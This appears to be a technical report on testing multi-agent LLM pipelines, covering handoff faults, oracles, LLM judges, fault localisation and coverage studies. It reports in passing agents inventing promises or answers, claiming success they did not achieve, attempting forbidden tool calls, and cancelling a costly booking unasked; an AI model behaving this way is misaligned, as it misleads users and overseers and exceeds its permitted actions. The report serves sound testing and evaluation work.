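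Suppose the sending agent writes message $m$ with probability $P(m)$, and the receiving agent mishandles that message with probability $P(\text{fault}\mid m)$. The fault rate of the handoff is

$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{fault}\mid m).$$

A test with a mocked sender measures $P(\text{fault}\mid m)$ for one message $m$ that the tester chose. If that message is complete and correct, the test can miss a fault that occurs regularly in the real pipeline.

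A mock can also send a faulty message on purpose. Say triage drops the fee condition in 2% of runs, and the booking agent then books a paid seat half the time, so 1% of runs end with an unwanted paid seat. Testing the whole pipeline takes 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this. Testing the agents separately takes 154 runs: 149 for triage to show the omission, and five for the booking agent with a mocked message that lacks the condition. But the tester then has to recognise an incomplete handoff without seeing the wrong booking it causes.

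## Deciding whether a tested interaction was correct

Recognising an incomplete handoff is a case of the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether an observed result is correct. The problem is harder for agents than for most software because one request can have several acceptable responses. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes agents' correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued."

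The source of the expected result also matters. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, points out that two oracles can look identical yet rest on different grounds. Suppose a test compares triage's handoff with a stored one. If the tester wrote the stored version from the passenger's request, a condition missing from triage's handoff makes the test fail. If the tester copied it from last week's run, the test detects only changes since that run and accepts any omission triage had already made.

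### The expected next event

As in the Siemens method, the statechart can serve as the oracle. The test fails if the agent produces an event that the model doesn't allow next, if it produces none within the time limit, or if the run ends outside a final state. These checks are enough to judge order and termination, and also routing if the event names include the recipient and the tester knows who the recipient should be.

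*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested rules of this kind on a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each refund request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and then replies. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, by changing one step in a correct run each time, and added 100 correct runs for comparison. A checker with eight rules about step order, amounts, identity and how runs end caught every fault in four of the six types and raised no false alarms.

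The checker missed all 50 runs that looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy, because none of its rules required the full sequence. A rule that did require it caught all 50. But when a language model ran the desk, that rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed. Some of these may contain real faults, but others may only have reached a sound result by a different route, so a statechart used as an oracle needs to include every acceptable sequence of steps.

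The checker also missed all 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise. One reply ended, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order," although no such subscription appeared in the run. True and false replies are the same event in the statechart, "reply", so a more detailed statechart would help only if it separated them.

### Checking the state after the run

A tester can judge a run by what it changed, without reading the messages. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the database after a run with the database that a reference sequence of tool calls would produce. In the airline example, several seats may be acceptable, so a better check is whether the new seat is on the aisle and the fee is zero. This check catches the $30 seat regardless of which agent lost the passenger's condition.

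State checks can also find faults that a transcript does not show. In a case from *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, an agent chose the right mail account and tool but stored the text "False" instead of the Boolean value false. The agent reported success, and only a check of the stored value's type revealed the fault.

But many faults still leave the correct final state. In 175 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the customer received the correct refund or escalation, so a state check could catch at most the other 125. A refund issued without an eligibility check can leave the same records as a proper one. If triage drops the fee condition and the booking agent happens to choose a free seat, the final booking is correct and the state check misses the faulty handoff.

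The check itself can also be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's scoring function resets the database, applies the reference solution and never restores the agent's changes. τ-bench's own runner reads the agent's result before the reset, but Chen's program scored each run again afterwards, so it often compared the reference solution with itself. Replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database reduced the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first.

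A faulty tool can also make a check give the wrong result. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited 34 tools from four benchmarks, all of which are supposed to change data, and confirmed seven defects. In a clinical benchmark, a tool reported that each write had succeeded although it wrote nothing, and the grader accepted that message as evidence. A tester therefore needs to read the database directly, and to try the check on a few runs with known faults before relying on it.

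### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation specifies how the results of related runs should compare. For example, a number and its negative have the same square, so a tester can check a squaring function on both without knowing the correct square of either. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea of metamorphic relations to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu.

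For the airline, the tester runs a request, changes it in a known way, and runs it again from the same starting state:

| Change to the request | Required result |
|---|---|
| Rephrase it | same handoff data and an equally acceptable seat |
| Move the fee condition to the beginning | same handoff data and an equally acceptable seat |
| Remove the fee condition | fee limit in the handoff changes from 0 to "no limit" |

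The third relation is the most useful for finding lost conditions. A triage agent that always drops the fee condition sends the same handoff however the passenger words the request, so it satisfies the first two relations. It fails the third because removing the condition from the request doesn't change the handoff.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies metamorphic relations to agents by comparing final states. For example, two descriptions of a task should produce the same booked meeting, though the agent may use different steps and wording. *LLMORPH* (Cho and Ruberto, 2026) automated 36 relations and applied them to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on four language benchmarks. These tests are weak evidence about current agent pipelines because the models are older and the tests concern a single model's text output.

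In Chen's experiments, changing the simulated customer's language made no clear difference to overall success, but it changed the breakdown rate of one agent's runs by a factor of two to ten. A relation that compared only success rates would have missed this. Chen doesn't treat the difference as proof of a fault, because an agent may legitimately respond differently to another language and because the effect reversed direction in a second task domain.

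A tester has the same difficulty with reordering requests. A passenger who asks about baggage and then a seat may reasonably get different handoffs from one who asks in the opposite order. Because agents also vary between identical runs, a single mismatched pair may be due to chance, so the tester has to compare rates over repeated runs.

### Asking the receiver to restate the message

The tester can also pause the pipeline after the handoff and ask the booking agent to list what the passenger wants and on what conditions. If the answer has fixed fields, ordinary code can compare it with the request the tester wrote. An answer without the fee limit shows that the condition was lost before the agent acted, even if the agent would later have picked a free seat by luck.

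Asking the question can change the behavior under test. With the whole conversation in view, the booking agent might find the fee condition only when asked. The tester should therefore ask in a copy of the run and let the original continue without the question. A correct restatement also doesn't guarantee a correct action.

This check has much less experimental support than model judges do. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses a related procedure with people. In one condition, an agent based on GPT-4o asks the participant to confirm the intent it has inferred before the robot acts. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) requires each agent to include a line labelled "Reference" that responds to earlier agents. If the label is missing, a program prompts the agent again, up to three times. The program checks only for the label, so "Reference: the passenger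 wants an aisle seat" would pass even though it omits the fee condition.

A tester can also measure whether the message affects the receiver. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) keeps a receiving agent's earlier reasoning and answer fixed while varying the message it gets. To apply this design to the booking agent, a tester would run the same conversation with and without the fee limit. If the agent chooses the $30 seat equally often in both cases, it isn't using the limit, even if it can repeat the limit accurately.

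### A language model as judge

A language model can read a trace and decide whether each message preserved the passenger's meaning. How well this works depends on what the model sees and what the tester asks it. Mohammadi tested a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 in two ways. When the model saw only the request and the final reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. When it saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

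The 61% is less impressive than it looks. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the correct run it came from. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, because it flagged the same share of the correct originals. Mohammadi therefore measures

$$\Delta=\text{share of faulty runs flagged}-\text{share of their correct originals flagged}.$$

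For the four types, $\Delta$ is 0 when the judge sees only the reply and 1 when it checks each step. $\Delta$ was 0.69 when the judge saw every step but was instructed to assess only the reply, so the instruction mattered too.

The experiment also allows a comparison with the other oracles. The second column follows from the descriptions of the faults, and the last two count the faults found out of 50:

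| Fault | Visible in the event names | Final outcome wrong | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | yes | 0 | 50 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | only if a failed lookup is a separate event | 0 | 50 |
| Refunds without an eligibility check | yes | 25 | 50 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | no | 50 | 50 |
| Stops early | yes | 50 | 48 |
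| Adds an invented promise | no | 0 | 9 |

The judge did worst on the invented promises, where the tester needs it most. It flagged one of them, an apology with a voucher, in all eight runs where that promise occurred, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. Checking each claim in the reply separately might help, though Mohammadi didn't test that.

Clear criteria seem to make judges much more reliable. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phones, a model judge checked individual requirements in 100 runs and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.89. Judging overall success is harder. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges with expert labels on 292 web-agent runs, of which 32% had succeeded. When the generative models called a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the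 successful runs and rejected the rest. These figures imply that they accepted roughly 2% to 9% of the failed runs. The models had no screenshots, which may partly explain why they rejected so many successful runs.

A judge's findings also can't affect a test result if the test program doesn't read them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations in which a human reviewer found 23 distinct defects. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion, and it never read the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the cart, and 113 were filed under "brand voice" because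 the scoring form had no suitable category. The result is therefore mostly evidence of flaws in the gate and the form, and only weak evidence of how many faults the judge could recognise.

People also miss faults. Two annotators independently labelled 80 of these conversations and agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had found a real defect that the other had missed.

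### Correcting a fault rate for judge errors

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Let $\theta$ be the share of faulty interactions, $s$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of sound interactions that it wrongly flags. The share of runs it flags is

$$p=\theta s+(1-\theta)f.$$

With 5% faulty interactions, a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones gives

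$$p=0.05\times0.80+0.95\times0.05=0.04+0.0475=8.75\%.$$

Only $0.04/0.0875\approx46\%$ of the flags are right. In 1,000 runs, about 88 are flagged, of which 40 have real faults, and another 10 faulty runs are missed. At the same fault rate, only about 9% of the flags from Mohammadi's reply-only judge would be right. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, and at that rate only 55% of its flags would be right.

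The tester can solve the equation for $\theta$ to correct the estimated fault rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.0875-0.05}{0.80-0.05}=5\%.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from medical screening. It corrects the overall rate but can't show which of the 88 flags are false.

To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to label some runs that the judge has also assessed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from these labels in the confidence interval. Without their small-sample adjustments, and with $n$ test runs, $m_1$ labelled faulty runs and $m_0$ labelled sound ones, the 95% interval extends

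$$\frac{1.96}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2s(1-s)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

on each side of the estimate. With 100 labelled runs of each kind, the margin in this example is at least 5.4 percentage points however many runs the judge assesses, so the data can't even rule out a fault rate near zero. With 1,000 labelled sound runs and the same 100 faulty ones, it can fall to 1.8 points. When faults are rare, most labels should go to sound runs, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.

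The correction fails if $s$ and $f$ are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also can't correct the result of a gate that flags nothing. For the ordering agent, $p=0$ gives an estimate of zero or less, although the reviewer found 23 defects.

The value of $s$ also depends on the kind of fault. An October rerun of Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops, but only 6 of the 13 faulty runs that occurred when a language model ran the desk, although all 13 had also stopped early. Suppose a tester uses $s=0.88$ from the inserted faults when the true value is 0.46. With a true fault rate of 5% and $f=0.05$, the corrected estimate is about 2.5%. A developer who changes the agent may therefore need new labels even if the judge stays the same.

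### When the judge and the agent are the same model

In those 13 faulty runs, the same model served as agent and judge. The seven runs that the judge missed had all stopped after looking up the order, with replies that read as if the issue had been resolved. The model might have made the same mistake about the procedure in both roles. But Mohammadi's inserted faults included no early stops of this kind, so a different model might have missed them too.

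Most research on this question concerns self-preference, the tendency of judges to favor their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes it as a systematic bias linked to models' ability to recognize their own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many studies count cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong. Those tend to be questions the judge finds hard, so it might have approved another model's wrong answer just as readily. The paper therefore compares how often a judge favors its own wrong answer with how often it favors a similarly wrong answer from a model of comparable ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

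The remedy for a judge's errors depends on their cause. Using a different model of similar ability as the judge should help against self-preference. If the question is too hard for the judge, the tester needs to use a stronger model or give the judge more information.

Several model judges aren't necessarily more accurate than one. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, asked models to locate and classify errors in long agent logs. A panel of GPT-5.5, Grok 4.6 and two versions of Claude Opus scored 0.431, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 0.482. Taking a majority vote over four answers from Opus 4.8 reduced its score to 0.430. Different models can also share a bias, which averaging their ratings wouldn't remove. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges'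 ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

A tester can make the judge less likely to repeat the agent's misreading by giving the judge information the agent didn't have. If the test states that the fee limit is zero, the judge only has to compare that limit with the handoff and doesn't have to interpret the passenger's sentence again.

### Locating the faulty step in a trace

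After a test fails, the developer still has to find the agent and step that caused it. Who&When, the public collection of failed runs mentioned earlier, has become a common test of whether models can do this. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 all 184 traces, along with the correct answer to each task. Their method starts from the final result and works backward through handoffs and repeated details, such as numbers and names, so the model reads mainly the steps connected to that result.

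In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the record matters on 220 other failed runs. The judge read each run either in full or without the text each agent had received. In another condition, it could rerun the system from a suspected step. The models they compared, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now dated.

| Traces and method | Right agent | Exact step |
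|---|---|---|
| Who&When, whole trace in one prompt | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When, following handoffs backward | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' inputs hidden | 56% | 19% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Length makes the task much harder. On the 58 Who&When traces with an average of 52 steps, Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step in 3.4% of cases from a single prompt and in 32.8% with Luo and colleagues' method. Raj and colleagues found that repeatedly telling a judge to look for unread evidence raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608 on logs with a median of 286,000 tokens. On the short Who&When traces, the same instructions lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437. Little was left unread, and the extra prompting may have led the judge to abandon correct answers.

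People also disagree about where failures begin. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Annotators working independently chose the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons and the same role in 66.1%, and experts then settled the disagreements. Luo and colleagues' method, using two smaller current models, found the agreed step in 22% and 24% of these runs.

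Part of the disagreement is about the definition. If triage sends a handoff without the fee condition and the booking agent follows it, LongRCA's rules place the fault at triage's message. Chen and colleagues place the fault where the failure became unavoidable, so they blame a later agent if it was supposed to check the handoff and missed the omission. Both answers are useful to a developer, who might repair the message or the check, but a judge that follows one definition will score badly under the other.

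An integration test can avoid some of this search if the handoffs have a field for the fee limit. Ordinary code can then check that field at every handoff and report the first message where it is wrong, however long the trace is.

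## Coverage measured on working agent pipelines

A check at a handoff can find a fault only if some test triggers that handoff. Three studies from 2026 measured test coverage in existing agent programs. One counted connections between agents and tools, another counted complete sequences of agents, and the third counted lines of the ordinary code around the model.

### A graph of agents, tools and handoffs

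Kahani and Bagherzadeh studied the airline's customer-service pipeline and nine other public programs built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. Their software loads a program's source code, finds the agents, tools and handoffs, and records them as a graph

$$G=(V_A,V_T,E_{\text{allow}},E_{\text{restrict}},E_{\text{del}}).$$

$V_A$ contains the agents and $V_T$ the tools. The other three sets contain the permitted pairings of agent and tool, the forbidden pairings, and the handoffs. There is a coverage criterion for each kind of obligation:

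| Criterion | Evidence in the trace | Airline | All ten programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | the agent takes part | 3 | 49 |
| Permitted tools | the agent calls the tool | 2 | 65 |
| Forbidden tools | the agent tries to call the tool, or something stops it | 4 | 248 |
| Handoffs | one agent transfers control to the other | 4 | 41 |
| Total | | 13 | 403 |

The absence of a forbidden call doesn't count as evidence, because a question about baggage, for example, would give an agent no reason to change a seat. Forbidden pairings make up 62% of all obligations. The largest program has 12 agents and 12 tools, and it permits only 12 of the 144 possible pairings.

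### Searching for a message that works

For each obligation, a language model writes a user message that should trigger it, without naming the agent or the tool. The test program sends the message and checks the trace. If the trace lacks the required evidence, the program shows the model what happened and has it write another message, for up to five attempts in total.

In one of the programs, an assistant should hand the conversation to a Spanish-speaking agent when the user prefers Spanish. The user's first message was in Spanish, but the assistant replied in Spanish instead of handing off the conversation. In the third message, the user said they were more comfortable in Spanish, and the assistant again did not hand off. In the fourth, the user asked for a reply in Spanish "or connect me with someone who can assist in Spanish", and the assistant made the handoff.

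The fourth message covers the obligation, but the earlier ones may be more useful to a developer, because they show a user who preferred Spanish not reaching the Spanish-speaking agent when they should have. A search for coverage discards such a run as an unsuccessful test, although it may reveal a fault in the pipeline.

Stopping at the first success inflates coverage, as repeated runs do. If each message has a 25% chance of triggering a handoff, at least one of five messages will trigger it about 76% of the time.

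### What the generated messages reached

Kahani and Bagherzadeh used gpt-4.1-mini both to write the messages and to run the agents. They replaced the tools with stand-ins that record each call, and evaluated each program once. The messages triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool calls (69%) and 31 of 41 handoffs (76%). The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but the results for the individual programs add up to the lower totals, which also match the number of connections in the graphs.

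The route to a tool strongly affected whether the messages triggered a call to it. In the four programs where every tool was at most one handoff from the starting agent, the messages triggered all seven permitted calls. They often failed to trigger a call when the target tool was two handoffs away or when two specialists had similar jobs.

Some obligations were probably impossible to meet. Of the 20 tool calls that no message triggered, 11 were in one investment program, where many of the listed "tools" were handoffs that the test program couldn't call as tools. Without the investment program, coverage of permitted tools rises from 69% to 78%.

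For forbidden tools, a high count is bad because it means the messages led agents to attempt calls they should not make. This happened for 23 of 248 pairings (9%). In a social media program, for example, a request for recent viral posts could lead an agent to try a web search that only another agent was supposed to run.

The airline's count was zero out of four, but it excludes one forbidden attempt. A message meant to make the seat-booking agent use the lookup tool led the triage agent to try it instead. Triage isn't allowed to use that tool either, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted an attempt only when it matched the agent and tool that the message targeted. In the original program, triage has no tools, so it couldn't have made the call. The criterion therefore estimates what an agent would try if a developer gave it the wrong tool.

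Kahani and Bagherzadeh also broke the airline's two tools on purpose. Each tool returned an internal error in one version and malformed data in another. A test passed if the agent called the tool, the program didn't crash, and the agent gave a real reply that didn't expose the raw error. All four tests passed. After an internal error, the agents told the user about a technical problem. After malformed data, they sometimes invented a plausible answer, which still passed because the test didn't check whether it was true. Coverage measures for agents often don't check correctness either. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which measures how many documented behaviors a set of tasks exercises, counts a behavior as covered even if the agent gets it wrong.

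### Legal paths through 16 programs

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 public programs built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework. One of them makes short videos using agents that act as script writer, voice actor, graphic designer and director. The director is supposed to make the video and then announce that the work is finished. But the program's settings didn't let any agent speak twice in a row, so the director could never make the announcement and the program looped. This is an interaction fault in the strict sense, because the director was capable of both steps but the turn-taking rules prevented the second.

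These programs have no formal specification, so FLARE has a language model write one from the source code. The specification covers the order in which agents act, how the run ends, each agent's tasks, and the tool calls. Human reviewers found 61 of the 64 parts correct.

A model also lists the legal paths, the orders in which the agents may act. These are the denominator for what Hui and colleagues call inter-agent coverage. The video program has one legal path if its order is fixed, and two if the agents can choose who acts next, because the voice actor and the graphic designer can then work in either order. If the model omits a legal path, coverage looks higher than it is.

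FLARE then runs each program many times, keeping the user's task the same so that the specification still applies. It varies the temperature, the model behind one of the agents or, where the order isn't fixed, the starting order. It favors changes that have already increased coverage. This finds unusual behavior efficiently, but some failures may occur only with a model or temperature that the developer would never use.

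Inter-agent coverage averaged 96.9%, compared with 87.4% for the best of three existing testing tools. The 96.9% average corresponds to 100% coverage in fifteen programs and 50% in one. A program that runs its agents in a fixed order needs only one successful run to reach 100%.

To find failures, one model compares the log with the specification and another reviews its findings. They receive the order of the agents, the tool calls, and excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each message. They could easily miss a passenger's condition that an agent drops elsewhere in a long message.

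FLARE found 61 failures, five of them crashes. Hui and colleagues group the other 56 by the part of the specification each one violates. The next table uses this report's own grouping, which sorts failures by whether the event names alone would reveal them. This grouping relies on the short labels Hui and colleagues gave to the causes.

| Failures | Event names show it | A check of the format shows it | Only a check of the content shows it |
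|---|---|---|---|
| Task (25) | 6: no response, repeated work | 2: malformed output | 17: ignored instructions, wrong role, refusal |
| Tool (16) | 12: missing call, tool error | 4: call doesn't match the tool's definition | 0 |
| Termination (11) | 11: stops too early or too late | 0 | 0 |
| Speaking order (4) | 4: agent acts out of turn | 0 | 0 |
| Total (56) | 33 | 6 | 17 |

By this count, a statechart could expose 33 of the 56 failures (59%) if it has an event for tool errors and specifies which calls are required. The true share among all faults is probably lower, because FLARE's judges receive the complete order of events but only excerpts of the messages. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because the paper's tables list eleven termination failures but its text describes ten.

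Fifteen of the 17 failures in the last column are ignored instructions. In one case, an agent that should have analysed property listings in Rome analysed listings in Milan instead, which produces the same events. Some of the 15 may not be interaction faults, because an agent can ignore its instructions without another agent causing it to.

### The tests that developers already have

Most developers don't use either of these tools. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured the existing test suites of ten popular open-source agent systems. They concentrated on ordinary code that depends on a model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call, finds the right function and runs it. For that code, they measured the share of lines and branches that the tests ran and the share of mutants that the tests caught:

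| System | Main use | Lines | Branches | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | coding | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | coding | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | general | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | fixing software issues | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | coding | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | fixing software issues | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | web browsing | 28% | 25% | 25% |
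| PR-Agent | code review | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | research | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | data science | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | | 44% | 41% | 34% |

About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were run without causing any test to fail. The tests therefore missed more than 40% of the mutants they ran.

Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 points where the code makes a decision based on a model's output. The tests tried every outcome at 26% of these points and did not reach half of them at all. They fully covered 38% of decisions about tool calls, the highest share, and 14% of decisions that coordinate agents and steps, the lowest. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because a schema lists the valid inputs, whereas coordination depends on what has happened earlier in the run. A statechart is meant to record that history.

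All ten systems use mocked models heavily, but not equally well. Kimi Code has reusable helpers that build valid model replies and scripted models that play out whole exchanges. OpenClaw also has many mocks, but its developers build them case by case. Comparing two systems can't show that the helpers made the difference, especially since OpenClaw has five times as much code.

Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that provides better evidence. It gives a language model the components' requirements for each other, including the fields of a valid reply and what must happen before a call. They tried it on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed in the ten systems, and its tests detected 43. A version of the generator without these requirements detected 15, and the best existing generators detected two. This is a strong argument for writing interface contracts down. But all the generators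 were given the function or class that contained the bug, and even the best one missed 83% of the bugs.

The same generator found 88 previously unknown bugs, and developers have confirmed 69 of them. In Browser Use, which operates a web browser for its user, the code that removes secrets from saved histories didn't check lists nested inside other lists, so a credential could remain in the file. Such bugs don't depend on which model the agent uses, so these results should stay relevant longer than those of the other two studies. But tests with a mocked model can't detect when one model misinterprets another's output.

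### Connections without states

A graph of agents and handoffs resembles a statechart but contains less information. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's graph shows that triage can hand off to seat booking, but not in which state or after which event. Apart from its tools, the graph amounts to a statechart with one state for each agent and no labels on the arrows.

The more detailed airline statecharts had six feasible combinations of sending transition and receiving state for that handoff, but the graph has only one obligation for it. A suite can therefore meet all 13 obligations without testing a passenger who says only "yes" or one who returns to change a seat again. Each test also begins a new conversation with a single message, so faults that need a longer history are unlikely to appear. Because stand-ins replace the tools, the tests don't check that the flight number is present before `update_seat`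 runs.

FLARE's legal paths add the order in which agents act, which the graph lacks. They can distinguish a run that returns to triage from one that doesn't, but they don't record what information an agent had or what it had already done when it received the work.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that more closely matches a statechart. The paper's tool, AgentEval, can only chat with the agent under test and has no access to its code. After 12 to 16 exploratory conversations, a language model gives each of the agent's replies a label such as "request confirmation". These labels become the graph's nodes, and the user's actions label the arrows. One graph, for an airline agent from the benchmark τ³-bench, had 46 nodes and 54 arrows.

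To test a node, AgentEval repeats the conversation that leads there and then makes one awkward move, such as confirming a cancellation before the agent has asked. The test therefore takes place in a known state, but that state is only the agent's latest activity, as in the machines that Cho and colleagues learned from traces. The graph can't serve as the oracle because it is a learned model, so a separate model has to judge the result. All four agents in the evaluation work alone, so the evaluation can't show how well the method would test handoffs.

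### Whether higher coverage found more faults

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, used their ten programs again to see which faults the tests would detect. They made 1,084 mutants, each with a single change, such as removing a handoff, giving an agent the wrong tool, lifting a restriction or deleting an agent's instructions. They ran each test three times and counted a mutant as detected if at least two runs differed from the original program's usual behavior. The experiment took 29,601 runs.

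They compared four suites. The third column counts mutants that changed which tools, handoffs or blocked calls appeared in the trace, and the last counts mutants that let an agent make a forbidden call:

| Suite | Obligations it includes | Changed traces detected | Forbidden calls detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% of all obligations | 49% | 40% |
| Task-based | every agent, and one tool for each | 56% | 50% |
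| Developer's quick check | agents within two handoffs of the start, and their tools | 72% | 56% |
| Full | all | 100% | 100% |

The full suite scores 100% by construction, because the percentages include only mutants that at least one of its tests detected. The smaller suites' results are more informative. These suites missed about half of the forbidden calls, since few of their tests give an agent a reason to make one. Suites for agents with access to sensitive tools should therefore include tests designed to elicit forbidden calls.

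The follow-up also suggests that the 9% from the first study understated the risk. When a mutant turned a forbidden call into a permitted one, at least one test got the agent to make that call in 116 of 126 cases. The two experiments were set up differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but developers shouldn't rely on an agent to leave a tool unused.

Even the full suite missed some serious changes. Of 80 mutants with a broken tool, 18 changed neither the agents' steps nor whether the final reply reported success. The agents in those 18 may have continued working with bad data, as the airline's agents did.

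Detection rose with coverage in this experiment, but so did the number of tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a well-known finding that coverage of ordinary code isn't strongly correlated with fault detection among suites of the same size. More tests also mean more chances of a false detection. Suppose an agent departs from its usual behavior in 20% of runs even when nobody has changed the program. The chance that at least two of three runs differ is

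$$3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3\approx10\%,$$

and with five independent tests, the chance that at least one of them "detects" a harmless change is about 42%. Running the unchanged program as if it were a mutant would show how large this effect is.

Lin and colleagues' experiment is a fairer comparison, because each method could write at most 50 tests for each agent. They counted how many different boundaries the tests covered, a boundary being a rule that the agent should enforce at a certain point, such as asking before it cancels. They also checked by hand which failures were real. These are the totals for the four agents, averaged over five repetitions:

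| How the tests were chosen | Different boundaries covered | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random points in recorded conversations | 127.0 | 7.8 |
| Model reads the conversations | 149.8 | 6.4 |
| Model also reads a summary of the graph | 150.8 | 4.2 |
| AgentEval aims at each node of the graph | 169.8 | 8.6 |

AgentEval covered the most boundaries and found the most confirmed failures. Random points came second in confirmed failures despite covering the fewest boundaries, so covering more boundaries didn't reliably find more faults. The differences in failures are also small enough to be due to chance, since the number found for a single agent often varied by one or two between repetitions.

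When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as the model behind FLARE, inter-agent coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6%, but the number of non-crash failures it found rose from 56 to 67. They think the newer model was better at comparing logs with specifications. If so, a better oracle mattered more than higher coverage, as in the study of ABB's safety controller. The results from the three existing tools support the same conclusion, since these tools covered most of the legal paths but reported only crashes because they had no way to recognise other failures.

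Results from related kinds of testing are mixed. In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), coverage-guided tests reached more of the agents' stored memories but didn't find correspondingly more failures. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) reports a clearer benefit for programs that models write from a prompt. Test suites that covered more of the prompt's requirements found more faults, even among suites of the same size.

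The difference may arise because prompt coverage counts things the program is supposed to do, while the other measures count parts of the system that a test has reached. For the airline, an obligation such as "the agent respects a limit on fees" would require a test that the handoff obligation doesn't.

Across Xiong and colleagues' ten systems, the correlation between line coverage and the share of mutants caught was 0.97. Much of this correlation is automatic, because tests can't catch a mutant in code they never run. Mutants may also be a poor guide to real faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that line coverage, branch coverage and mutation scores were all weak predictors of fault detection when language models wrote both the code and the tests.

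### Single runs, small programs and older models

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran their coverage study only once, so nobody knows how much the 76% for handoffs would change in a second run. The mutation study repeated each test but used the same model, gpt-4.1-mini, which dates from 2025. In November 2026 they still listed a repeat with other models as future work. The result is hard to predict, because a stronger model might follow its handoff instructions more reliably, or it might answer more requests itself, as the assistant did with the Spanish speaker.

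The closest to a repeat on newer models is Lin and colleagues' study, whose agents used a July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The results still varied considerably. AgentEval covered an average of 46 boundaries for the airline agent, with a standard deviation of 6.2 over the five repetitions. The newer agents also still made serious mistakes. When a customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking, the agent cancelled it without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message.

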